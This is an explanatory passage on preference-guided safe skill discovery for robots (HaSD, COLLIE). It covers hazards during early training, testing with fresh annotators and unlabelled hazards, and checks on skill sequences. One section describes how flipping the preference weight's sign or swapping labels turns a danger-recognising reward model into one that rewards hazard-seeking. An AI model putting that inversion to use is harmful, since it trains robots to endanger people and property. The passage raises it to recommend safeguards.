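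A reward model, however accurate, can't protect the robot during training that happens before the model exists. HaSD first trains with diversity as the only reward, for 400 episodes in the 2D room and 750 in the hazard room of Safety Gymnasium. Under COLLIE's settings, the robot completes 2,000 rounds of eight episodes, or 3.2 million steps, before anyone labels a clip.

People can judge little from the first clumsy movements, so any protection in this phase has to come from limits the team sets in advance.

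Both studies score only the finished skills, so their results don't include hazards the agents entered while learning. A team that plans to train on a real robot should first run the whole process in simulation and count how often the agent enters a hazard before people give their first answer, while they are answering, and after their last answer. If the count before the first answer is high, the team should block dangerous actions, since later answers can't prevent those entries.

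### Turning the preferences upside down

In the earlier example of the straight path and the detour, the agent earns reward for being in the hazard if $\alpha$, the weight that HaSD gives to people's preferences, is negative. With $\alpha = -1$, the straight path's three steps in the hazard raise its total from 10 to 13, while the safe detour still earns 8. The agent can also earn 1 per step by standing still in the hazard.

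Hussonnois and colleagues therefore recommend that applications keep $\alpha$ positive. A program can easily reject negative values, which prevents accidents, but this won't stop someone who has the training code and the reward model, because they can reverse the sign of every score. Since a reward model that recognises danger can also be used to train dangerous behaviour, the team should control access to it as carefully as to the robot.

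The version with an adjustable $\alpha$ is probably harder to misuse after training, since it works poorly outside the range of values it trained with. COLLIE could be easier to misuse, because someone could swap its "good" and "bad" labels without training a reward model at all. (Nobody has tested either case.)

A sign error in the code would have the same effect as deliberate misuse. The team can catch one by scoring ten obviously good clips and ten obviously bad ones before training starts.

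### The acceptance test, in order

The team should first recruit new annotators, because the later checks depend on their judgement. These annotators should not have designed the training or answered its questions, and they should see random clips of the finished skills without the learned scores. Bakshi and Bose found that the choice of annotator mattered when they used 100 human comparisons to decide how far the planner should trust the reward model. When the comparisons came from the author whose answers had trained the model, the drawer opened in five of ten runs. With the other author's comparisons, the planner relied on the model much less and the drawer opened every time. At least two people should judge each clip, so that the team knows how often people disagree with each other before it treats the model's disagreement with them as an error.

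The next check uses a type of hazard that nobody labelled. Before the first session, the team sets one type aside, such as loose cables, and keeps it out of every question and rule. After training, the team counts how often the agent runs into that hazard when it uses its skills. In the experiments with HaSD and COLLIE, the simulated annotator knew every hazard that the experimenters later scored, so those results don't show whether the skills avoid unfamiliar ones. An agent that senses only its coordinates, as in the 2D room, can't avoid a hazard that someone adds later, because the hazard doesn't change what the agent senses. A robot with a camera might do better. If it fails, the team needs new labels or a physical barrier for each new kind of hazard.

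Then the team should look at the worst skills as well as the average, because a summary can hide poor results. On Ant Range, about 81% of the cells that COLLIE's skills visited were safe, and its best skill scored 674 on a later movement task. But its average skill scored −913, slightly below the −894 of the unguided LSD. A skill lost 20 points for each step outside the circle, so the average skill must have spent more than a quarter of its time there. Luan and colleagues report the average and the best skill but not the worst. In simulation, a team can run 1,000 skills, rank them by time spent in hazards, and have the fresh annotators watch the worst 50.

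A team should test sequences of skills last, since there is little point in combining skills that fail on their own. Luan and colleagues trained a controller that changed Half-Cheetah's skill every 25 steps to reach a goal, with a penalty of 20 for flipping. The controller did better with COLLIE's skills than with those from unguided methods. However, it learned to avoid flips because of the penalty, so the test doesn't show what a controller trained without one would do with the same skills. HaSD's navigation test was stricter because its controller received no penalty for entering hazards, and it did enter them. A team should therefore train the controller on its real tasks without a safety penalty, log every hazard entry and note which skills came just before it. If two skills are safe alone but often precede an accident when run in succession, the team can forbid that pairing.
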